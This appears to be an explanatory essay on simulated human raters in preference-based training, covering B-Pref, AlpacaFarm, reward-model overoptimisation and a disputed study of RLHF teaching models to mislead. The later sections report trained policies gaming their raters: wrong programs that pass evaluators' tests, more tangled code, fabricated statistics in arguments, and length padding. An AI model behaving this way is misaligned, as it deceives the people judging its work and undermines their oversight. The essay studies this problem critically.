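Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point for each step of good walking and 0 for any other step. Each clip has 20 steps. In clip A, the robot walks well for the first 12 steps and stumbles for the last 8. In clip B, it stumbles for the first 10 steps and walks well for the last 10. The table uses the benchmark's values for β, γ and ε, but the two thresholds are invented for this example.

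| Teacher | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | A (12 points against 10) |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A with probability 0.88 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B (6.5 against 3.1) |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 0.90 |
| Skipping | declines if both totals are below 15 | No answer |
| Equal-preference | calls a tie if totals differ by less than 3 | Tie |

The myopic teacher prefers clip B because its good walking comes later. The good walking in clip B fills the last ten steps, whose weights run from 1 back to 0.9^9 and sum to 6.5. The good steps in clip A have weights from 0.9^8 back to 0.9^19, which sum to only 3.1.

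On this pair, the stochastic and mistaken teachers are hard to tell apart. But if the totals differed by only 0.2 points, the stochastic teacher would pick the better clip 55% of the time and the mistaken teacher still 90%. If they differed by 10 points, the stochastic teacher would almost never be wrong, while the mistaken one would still be wrong one time in ten. Human raters seem to make both kinds of error. They change their minds mostly about close pairs, as we saw with chatbot answers, but they also get some obvious ones wrong. Ibarz and colleagues observed 5–10% wrong labels among Atari annotators, so an ε of 0.1 is at the high end for them. There is no comparable check on β = 1, whose effect depends on the units of reward. If the simulator gave 10 points per step, the same stochastic teacher would choose clip A practically every time.

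Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers, which give wrong labels. Skipping pairs or marking them as tied did not have this effect, and on a difficult four-legged walking task it led to better results than the ideal teacher's answers.

However, none of these teachers gives a policy much to exploit. With the stochastic and mistaken teachers, the clip with more true reward is always more likely to win. Skips and ties provide less information but don't favour the worse clip. The myopic teacher does err systematically, but much of its bias should average out because the policy can't control where a clip begins and ends, and the reward model scores each step without knowing its place in the clip. B-Pref is a reasonable test of whether learning still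 works when labels are unreliable, but it provides little evidence about whether a policy will learn to fool its raters.

Like other scripted annotators, each teacher also simulates a single rater who doesn't tire or learn. Its β is the same for every pair of clips, although Christiano and colleagues suspected that Qbert clips were unusually hard to judge.

The most important thing B-Pref holds fixed is probably the simulator's true reward, r. Every teacher in the benchmark starts from r and reports it more or less accurately. No setting produces a teacher who would rather see the ball hit than a point scored. Lee and colleagues concede that each flaw alone may not match real behaviour and suggest combining several, but a teacher with all of them would still start from the same r.

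### Scripted labels compared with people's

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled pairs of three-second clips themselves and had an ideal scripted teacher label the same pairs. They trained reward models on each set of labels, then used those models to supply the rewards for training policies on existing recordings of robots. One type of reward model scored each step in isolation, another took earlier steps into account, and the third, their own Preference Transformer, also learned which moments matter most.

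The table shows their average scores over eight runs. A score of 100 on the maze and locomotion tasks matches an expert policy. The robot arm scores are the percentage of successful attempts.

| Reward model | Maze, scripted | Maze, human | Locomotion, scripted | Locomotion, human | Arm, scripted | Arm, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 26 | 20 | 80 | 62 | 77 | 73 |
| With memory | 39 | 24 | 86 | 71 | 73 | 69 |
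| Preference Transformer | 50 | 49 | 80 | 84 | 78 | 75 |

On the locomotion tasks, a researcher with only scripted labels would have picked the model with memory, which scored 13 points lower than Preference Transformer on human labels. Kim and colleagues warn of this kind of case when they write that evaluation on scripted teachers "can generate misleading information". But the reversal depends on one noisy task with a hopping robot, where Preference Transformer averaged 39 on scripted labels with a standard deviation of 29. Without that task, Preference Transformer would have come first on both kinds of label.

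The averages also hide large differences that cancel out. Preference Transformer's maze scores average 50 and 49 for the two teachers, but human labels raised its score from 23 to 42 in one large maze and lowered it from 45 to 20 in another.

The maze scores are also a poor guide to what either teacher taught, because the maze software had a bug. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) report that the recordings assume a goal that moves from one attempt to the next, but the test always used the same goal. When they corrected this, the score of the policy-training algorithm that Kim and colleagues had used dropped from 62 to 1.5 on one of the medium mazes, even with the true reward.

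Kim and colleagues also compared the labels directly and found that the scripted and human teachers disagreed often on every task. In one pair of clips, the scripted teacher preferred a four-legged robot that was closer to the goal, but the person preferred the other because the first robot had flipped onto its back. In another pair, the scripted teacher ignored a two-legged robot's fall.

We should be careful about treating these results as facts about human judgment, because the human teachers were following written instructions that differed from the simulator's reward. The maze instructions were to mark down a fallen robot even if it was nearer the goal, and those for the walking robot were similar. Adding a penalty for falling to the scripted teacher could remove many of the disagreements, but the comparison does not show how many would remain, or how many of the human labels were mistakes.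 The human teachers were also experts who knew the robots well, so crowdworkers might disagree more often with the script and with each other.

An and colleagues reused some of these human labels, added more of their own, and compared three ways of learning from them. Two combined Preference Transformer with an algorithm for training the policy, either IQL or CQL. The third, their own method, skips the reward model and moves the policy directly towards preferred clips and away from rejected ones. When they switched from human to scripted labels, their method and the IQL version performed much as before, but the CQL version did far worse.

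The CQL and IQL versions used the same kind of reward model, so whether scripted labels give the same outcome as human ones depends partly on the training algorithm. The drop here came with scripted labels, whereas Kim and colleagues' simpler reward models did worse on human labels. Researchers therefore can't assume that scripted labels are the easier test and simply discount results obtained with them. An and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of label should not be treated as interchangeable. However, both comparisons used an ideal scripted teacher, so they don't show whether B-Pref's imperfect teachers match human raters any better.

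### Reward or regret

All the scripted teachers so far judge a clip by adding up the reward earned in it. Kim and colleagues cite a proposal by Knox and colleagues (2022) that people instead judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point.

Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for reaching the goal, and each clip lasts five steps. In clip A, the robot starts three steps from the goal, wanders, and arrives on the fifth step. It earns 15 points but could have earned 17, so its regret is 2. In clip B, the robot starts 15 steps away and walks five steps straight towards the goal. It earns −5 points but wastes no steps, so its regret is 0. A teacher who adds up reward prefers A by 20 points, while one who judges by regret prefers B.

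Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices in a simple grid world better than summed reward did. Regret also seems to better explain the behaviour of the Enduro contractors, who rewarded progress towards passing a car before the agent scored any points. But judging by regret requires some idea of the best behaviour from any position. That is easy in a small grid and much harder in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where a rater's guess about what will help later may be wrong. The annotators whose encouragement trapped agents in fruitless movements may have been making such guesses.

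If people judge by regret but the reward model assumes they judge by total reward, the model will misinterpret their choices. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* shows that, in the worst case, even a slight mismatch can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong.

The Bradley-Terry formula suggests how this can happen. When people almost always choose the better clip, a small error in the assumed rate of mistakes can produce a large error in the inferred reward gap between the clips. If the assumed chance p of choosing the better clip is off by a small amount δ, the inferred gap is off by about δ / (p(1 − p)). Near an even split, an error of one percentage point shifts the gap by 0.04. But the gap rises from 4.6 when people choose the better clip 99% of the time to 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%, and it grows without limit as the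 share approaches 100%.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's more hopeful result, that the average error stays small, holds only under certain conditions. Under those conditions, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. The main condition is, roughly, that the assumed model is strongly log-concave: the logarithm of the probability of the observed behaviour, plotted against the reward, curves downwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere, so rewards far from the best fit are a clearly worse match for the behaviour. For a single Bradley-Terry comparison, where p is the probability of preferring one option, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.01 at 99%. The condition therefore holds only if the gaps in reward stay within some limit. The guarantee also covers only the behaviour from which the reward was inferred,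 and training moves the policy away from that behaviour.

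## AlpacaFarm: simulated crowdworkers tuned to match real ones

Chatbots have no built-in score like those in Atari games and robot simulators, so researchers who simulate chatbot raters can check the simulation only against people. Dubois and colleagues did this in 2023 with AlpacaFarm, a simulator for testing training methods before paying for human labels. They trained one set of chatbots on simulated comparisons of answers and another on human comparisons, using the same 10,000 instructions, then looked at how the two sets performed.

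### Building the annotators

Dubois and colleagues first trained LLaMA 7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate 10,000 example answers. The trained model then wrote pairs of answers, and crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked the better one in each pair. To choose these workers, the researchers gave 34 people a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, which is chance level. Both steps made the group more uniform than crowdworkers at large, and the second also made it slightly more like GPT-4.

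The simulated crowd has 13 annotators, each a prompt to one of three OpenAI models. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use an older model, Davinci003. The prompts differ in format and in the worked examples they contain, and two tell GPT-4 to prefer long or short answers. The models also sample their verdicts with some randomness, so the same annotator may choose differently if asked twice.

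The researchers reversed 25% of the simulated choices at random to imitate people's inconsistency more strongly. They did this by replacing half of the choices with coin tosses, about half of which reversed the original choice. This also halved the cost, to $6 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with about $300 for crowdworkers. They used the flips only in training, and scored finished chatbots with the same 13 annotators without flips, because random flips do not change which chatbot wins more often.

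For comparison, AlpacaFarm also trained chatbots on the verdicts of a single GPT-4 prompt, set up to always give the same verdict on the same pair.

### Agreement on labels and rankings

Dubois and colleagues used the majority choice of three crowdworkers as their reference. Without flips, the 13 simulated annotators matched it 65% of the time, as did the single GPT-4 prompt. A crowdworker outside the vote matched it 66% of the time. Reversing a quarter of the 13 annotators' choices lowers their expected agreement to about 57.5%.

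Since chance agreement is 50%, people and programs could often err on different pairs and still produce these figures. Majority votes remove some of the random variation, but the majority of four simulated annotators still differed from the majority of four crowdworkers on 35 to 38% of pairs. Part of that gap is random variation in the human votes, because two panels of four crowdworkers would not always agree either. These answers had no ground truth, so the comparison cannot show whether simulated annotators and crowdworkers make the same errors.

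The match on style was closer. Crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. Crowdworkers preferred answers containing lists 69% of the time and the simulated annotators 63%. The simulated annotators also had two biases of their own, favouring whichever answer came first and answers written by the same model that was judging. Randomising the order corrected for the first bias.

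The main test was whether simulation ranks training methods in the same order as people do. The table gives win rates, the percentage of cases in which the judge preferred the chatbot's answer to Davinci003's. The 13 simulated annotators supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts for the simulated column, and crowdworkers supplied both for the human column.

| Method | Simulated | Change | Human | Change |
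|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7 | | 44.3 | |
| PPO | 46.8 | +10.1 | 55.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | +8.3 | 50.7 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | +5.2 | 45.7 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | −0.1 | 37.9 | −6.4 |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Best-of-1024 samples 1,024 answers from the starting model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Expert iteration trains the model to imitate answers picked this way, and binary FeedME trains it to imitate the preferred answer in each labelled pair.

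Across all the models in the study, the rank correlation between simulated and human win rates was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. That includes models the researchers had not trained, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA. For these, only the judge differed, and almost any judge would rank GPT-4 above the original LLaMA. Without them, the correlation was 0.94 across six models. One neighbouring pair was swapped, and both models in that pair had learned only from example answers. The four methods in the table that use preferences ranked in the same order in simulation and with humans, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

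The ranking doesn't show how much the methods' effects differed in size. Expert iteration raised the win rate by five points in simulation but only one with human raters, and FeedME lowered it only with human raters. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so any of these gaps could be chance. Still, a developer deciding whether expert iteration was worth the extra computation would have reached different conclusions from the simulated and human results.

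### Overoptimisation and label noise

Dubois and colleagues then optimised harder, by running PPO for more steps or choosing among more answers. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. The win rate also rose and fell with the 13 annotators with flips, but it did not fall with the single GPT-4 judge. That judge also rated best-of-1024 much higher than PPO, although crowdworkers preferred PPO. A developer relying on GPT-4 alone would have thought it safe to keep optimising long after the win rate with human labels had begun to fall.

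The researchers suspected that the difference came from how much the labels varied. They measured how often a single annotation differed from the majority of three others.

| Annotator | Share differing from majority | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| 13 annotators, no flips | 0.26 | No |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 annotators, 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes |

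AlpacaFarm also tested the two sources of variability separately. Using thirteen annotators without flips produced no overoptimisation, while adding flips to the single GPT-4 judge seemed to produce it. The effect was strongest with both, but came mostly from the flips.

This helps to explain why high label agreement did not secure agreement in outcomes. GPT-4 and a crowdworker missed the majority choice about equally often, but only GPT-4's misses were consistent, a difference that an agreement rate does not capture. A reward model can learn a consistent judge's rule, including any odd preferences, from 10,000 examples. If about 2,500 of the labels are wrong at random, the reward model has no rule to learn from them and ends up with errors of its own. Harder optimisation then finds answers that the reward model scores too highly.

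In the GPT-4 runs, GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the trained chatbots, so anything it consistently overvalued would have counted as an improvement.

The noisy pool's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tuned the pool to produce overoptimisation. They tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that worked. By their own measure of variability, this made the pool noisier than human crowdworkers, who scored 0.35, about halfway between the pool without flips and the pool with them. Linear interpolation puts the human level at about 13% flips, but even 17.5% did not produce overoptimisation.

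That estimate is rough, but if it is about right, random inconsistency at the human level does not account for the overoptimisation seen with human labels, and something else about those labels contributed. People's errors may fall mainly on close pairs, where reversals did more damage in Wu's corruption experiment, or their preferences may be harder for a reward model to learn than GPT-4's. However, the researchers tested the flip rates only with best-of-n sampling and simulated judges.

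### Trained in simulation, judged by people

The most direct test of outcome agreement in AlpacaFarm had crowdworkers judge chatbots that had learned from simulated labels.

| Training | Win rate according to crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 with human labels | 51% |
| PPO on the single GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO on 13 annotators with flips | 43% |

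Training on the single GPT-4 judge achieved about half of the improvement that human labels gave. Training on the noisy pool achieved none, even though that pool imitated human labels better in the overoptimisation test. Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and performance, because label flips make the simulator behave more like people but also make the reward model worse. They therefore recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods that developers will later retrain on human labels, and a single consistent judge for using the simulated labels directly.

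Something besides noise probably contributed. Human labels were noisy too, and training on them added 11 points. PPO on the noisy pool also gained ten points according to the 13 annotators without random flips, who have the same underlying preferences, but crowdworkers saw no gain. The policy therefore seems to have learned something that the simulated annotators liked and people did not, a systematic difference that the agreement rates did not reveal.

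The researchers tuned PPO separately for simulated and human labels, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model ended up ten times weaker in simulation (0.002 against 0.02). The two penalties are not directly comparable because the reward scores were on different scales, but the policy trained on simulated labels may have had more freedom to drift.

### A reward model in place of the human rater

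*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that overoptimisation can occur even when labels contain no random errors. In place of human raters, the study used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels and supplied the proxy reward. As optimisation against the proxy continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

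Gao and colleagues found formulas for the curve. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and wrote d for its square root. The gold score R, set to zero at the start, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

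Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling, values invented for illustration. The gold score then peaks at d = 2. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. The gold score is 1.00 there, 0.95 with 1,024 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers worked out the best-of-n formula from runs with no more than 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000. In their experiments, larger proxies and more labels made the decline milder.

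Random error in the proxy's scores would not by itself make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. In general, the gold score rises on average by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each extra point of proxy score. More optimisation therefore still helps, although in this example the gold score rises only half as much as the proxy score.

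The gold score falls only if the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from familiar answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a training set in which longer answers are always better. The proxy learns to reward length, and keeps doing so even when the policy's answers are so long that extra length no longer helps.

Random flips can make AlpacaFarm's reward model unreliable in this way because it learns from only 10,000 comparisons. With enough labels, the flips would average out.

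Gao and colleagues' labels had no flips, but their proxies were all smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a 2023 paper that uses the same setup, explains the size gap as a way to simulate human preferences too complex for any finite network to capture. AlpacaFarm's reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter model, and the labels from one GPT-4 prompt may have been easy for it to imitate. It is also possible that the decline would have appeared under GPT-4 with further optimisation.

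Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels during training. If α and β stay the same in every round, splitting training into k rounds with fresh labels lets the policy move k times as far before the gold score peaks. They expect this to stop holding when the rounds become too short. The estimate also assumes that the rater's standards stay the same across rounds, which is true of the gold model by construction.

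Later work has found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the exact shape is uncertain. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's RLHF Book course says that in a typical RLHF run, the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline.

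A gold model cannot be wrong in these experiments, because its score defines quality. The policy can exploit the proxy but not the rater, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. They cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as an example of what this leaves out. They also warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for models that are.

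### The human-rated curve

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had already drawn an overoptimisation curve with people as the judges. They trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. They optimised several policies against this reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually higher reward went with lower human ratings.

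Some of the reward models' errors were clearly not copied from people. One test used a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored summaries higher about two-thirds of the time when "What should I do?" was added to the end, while a version with 6.7 billion parameters did so only a quarter of the time. In another test, labellers edited summaries to improve them. When the edited version was shorter, other labellers preferred it 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 to 66% of the time.

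The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 71% of pairs written by a model trained only on example summaries, and on 62% of pairs written by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Labellers' agreement with one another was also lower on the second set, at 60% (with a standard error of about 6 points) against 69%. The reward model may have been worse at judging the summaries that reinforcement learning produced, or those summaries may have been closer to one another in quality and so harder for anyone to tell apart.

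Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether labellers' standards changed over the project. Most batches included some comparisons between summaries people had written of their own posts and summaries from a model trained to imitate them. Labellers' preference between these two sources stayed roughly constant. This is some evidence that closely supervised people can be as steady as a fixed script, but it does not show whether they were adapting to the habits of the newer policies.

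### Errors that the curve misses

The final judges in AlpacaFarm and the Reddit experiment came from the same groups that supplied the training labels, so the curves show where the policy stopped pleasing its raters. If those raters make a systematic error and the reward model learns it, the policy can exploit the error while its ratings go up.

The project that preceded the Reddit experiment seems to have run into this. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers were instructed to penalise inaccurate summaries but not copied ones, and the policy learned to copy from the article. One explanation in the paper is that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones, but according to Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers on that project thought the summaries were fairly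 poor.

The researchers found this problem through their own reading, and it would not have shown up in the curve. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training labellers closely and monitoring their work. Their labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

Random flips do not favour one kind of answer over another, so they cannot reproduce the copying, or the dropped balls in the Atari experiments. But AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators do have at least one systematic preference, which comes from the language models rather than the flips. Like the crowdworkers, they favoured longer answers, and training on either group's feedback made answers much longer. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. Best-of-16 sampling raised this to 570, and PPO raised it further. Crowdworkers even ranked the 7-billion-parameter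 PPO chatbot slightly above ChatGPT, with win rates of 55% and 53%. Dubois and colleagues found this surprising and thought the likely reason was that they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. If the extra length was padding, the policy had raised its win rate by exploiting its human raters.

### Simulators trained on human choices

AlpacaFarm's annotators were prompted language models from 2023. A simulator can also learn directly from human choices, as Gao and colleagues' gold model did. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, takes this approach, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator scores both answers in a pair, converts the difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and uses that probability to pick one at random.

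This noise is more realistic than uniform flips because, like the noise in B-Pref's stochastic teacher, it mostly affects pairs whose two options are nearly equal. The simulator may also have learned systematic preferences from people's choices, such as one for confident writing. If so, it would keep them unchanged throughout training, as any script would.

Asghari and colleagues used the simulator to test a training method that continuously updates the reward model and the policy and collects judgments on the pairs where the reward model's predictions are least certain. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, the method matched what conventional RLHF achieved with 200,000. Extrapolating, they expect a thousandfold reduction in data at a million choices.

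The same simulator supplied the training choices and calculated the final win rates. The researchers tested on 1,000 new prompts, which guards against a policy that has only learned the training prompts, but not against one that has learned the simulator's weaknesses. They argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policies and so makes more complex choices. That addresses the concern that the rater is too easy to copy, but a complex simulator can still differ from people, especially on the unfamiliar answers that training encourages. If the policy exploited such a difference, its win rate would rise.

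The paper reports no test with human raters. At AlpacaFarm's 2023 prices, crowdworkers could judge one finished policy on 805 instructions for $242, which would show whether people also prefer the new method's answers. Testing whether the new method still needs fewer labels would cost more, because both methods would have to learn from human choices. At $300 per 1,000 comparisons, the labels would cost about $6,000 for the new method and $60,000 for the conventional one.

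## A proxy reward tested on human evaluators, and its failed replication

Wen and colleagues watched people check computer programs, then wrote a script to imitate them. In 2024 they trained a policy on that script, trained other policies to answer questions about long texts, and paid people to judge the results. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. In December 2025, three other researchers argued that faults in the training setup had produced much of the reported effect. The dispute is mostly about how much the simulated annotators could see compared with the people they stood in for.

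### A script based on how people test code

The programming problems came from APPS, a public collection in which each problem has a description, a reference solution and unit tests (34 on average). Each test runs the program on one input and checks the output. Wen and colleagues used these tests as the ground truth, counting a program as correct only if it passed all of them.

The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people decide whether a program works. Participants mostly wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers then gave a program a proxy reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that most of the starting model's programs passed. A program that sorts short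 lists correctly but fails on long ones would probably earn the full reward.

The researchers later compared the script with the people who judged programs in the main study. Its verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, while one person's verdicts correlated with another's at 0.63. True correctness correlated with human verdicts at 0.49, so the script predicted people's judgments better than correctness did.

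The small gap between the script's correlation with one person (0.59) and the correlation between two people (0.63) overstates how well the script captures human judgment. Each person's verdicts vary somewhat at random, and this variation lowers the correlation twice when two people are compared but only once when a person is compared with a fixed script. If the variation is independent from person to person, a script that captured everything human judgments have in common would correlate with one person's verdicts at the square root of 0.63, or about 0.79. At 0.59, the script misses a good deal of what the evaluators share.

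These figures also measure label agreement, and some of that comes from easy cases. A fully correct program passes the two tests and usually satisfies people too. To measure error agreement, we would have to check whether people and the script accept the same wrong programs. The script matches human labels better than true correctness does, which suggests some overlap in errors but doesn't show how much.

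### The reading task

For the second task, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words). They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had established which answer was correct. The policy, built on Meta's Llama 2 7B, chose an option and wrote an argument for it.

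Wen and colleagues trained separate policies against two reward models. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' answers. The task-specific reward model was trained on 8,525 human judgments from Khan and colleagues' 2024 study of debate, in which people judged arguments about QuALITY questions. None of the policies was trained on feedback from the people who later judged it.

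### The human study

The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelancing website, to judge the arguments. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had chosen these evaluators from 45 readers and 20 programmers after a trial round of ten items. They dropped readers with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and programmers who were careless or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's answers. The remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than ordinary raters.

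Readers had three minutes per question and could see the whole passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions. They didn't know which model had written an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

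Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for any other. Programmers earned $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75% confidence, $2 if they were unsure or wrong at 75%, and $1 if they were wrong with full confidence. This scheme rewards overconfidence. A programmer who thought a program had a 60% chance of being correct could expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and only $3.20 from claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering 50%, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as probabilities.

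| Setting | Approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate is the share of all judgments that were wrong, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people approved. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings.

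We can estimate roughly which outputs received the extra approvals, because approving a wrong output raises both approval and the error rate, while approving a correct one raises approval and lowers the error rate. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 points), so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, errors rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6, which suggests that people also rejected more correct answers.

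The readers were poor judges before any RLHF. They were wrong 41 to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about a fifth of the average passage in three minutes.

The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, because the rate can otherwise rise without any answer becoming more convincing. Suppose the starting model gets 60 questions wrong, 30 with obvious mistakes that people accept 10% of the time and 30 with subtle mistakes that people accept 50% of the time. Its overall rate is 30%. If training fixed the obvious mistakes and did nothing else, the rate would rise to 50%. On the 30 questions that both versions got wrong, it would be 50% before and after. In the reading task, each question had only one wrong option, so both versions chose the same one on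 these questions, and any difference in approval must come from the argument.

### How the trained policies fooled people

The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator tried. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for the problem, while the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

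The policy was not trained on these people's tests, so what it learned from the script carried over to human evaluators. In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, the policy trained on noisy simulated annotators showed no improvement when crowdworkers judged it.

The wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could no longer follow the code had to rely on their tests. The script only runs tests, so training seems to have made evaluators judge more like the script than they did with the starting model's clearer programs.

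In the reading task, both the starting model and the trained policy made up evidence, but the trained policy's was more believable. One argument contained fabricated statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent, while the starting model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot.

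Carelessness does not seem to explain the results. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for nine of the ten programmers and for more than 70% of the readers in each reading setting. With so few programmers, though, the evidence for that group is only just significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with the ground truth as the reward. Correctness rose, and in a human study of 160 questions the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the proxy rewards. This suggests that the policies learned to mislead because the proxies were flawed, rather than because of reinforcement learning itself. It doesn't show whether the proxies had the same flaws as human evaluators.

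### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) take up that question in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which the ICLR 2026 blog track also published. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on end-user feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid annotators' judgments.

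They had first rerun the reading task because they wanted to build on it. The proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. But in each run, the trained policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time, which the original team had not known.

A possible reason is in the code, which cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage, before showing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the short one contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for about 86–88% of the examples. GPT-4o is not a perfect judge of this, but it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

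The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, not the story. The policy also lacked the relevant passage. Suppose a reward has one part for being right and another for sounding persuasive. Without the passage, the policy could do little to increase the first part, and the reward model had little basis for awarding it. The easiest way to earn more reward was therefore to sound persuasive, for example by inventing quotations that the reward model could not check.

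### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model. Llama 2 can't process texts that long, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B. They also rewrote the prompts and had the policy reason before choosing an option. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. In an appendix, they report that accuracy rose from 36% to 70% during training. The starting figure may be lower there partly because unfinished answers were common early in training.

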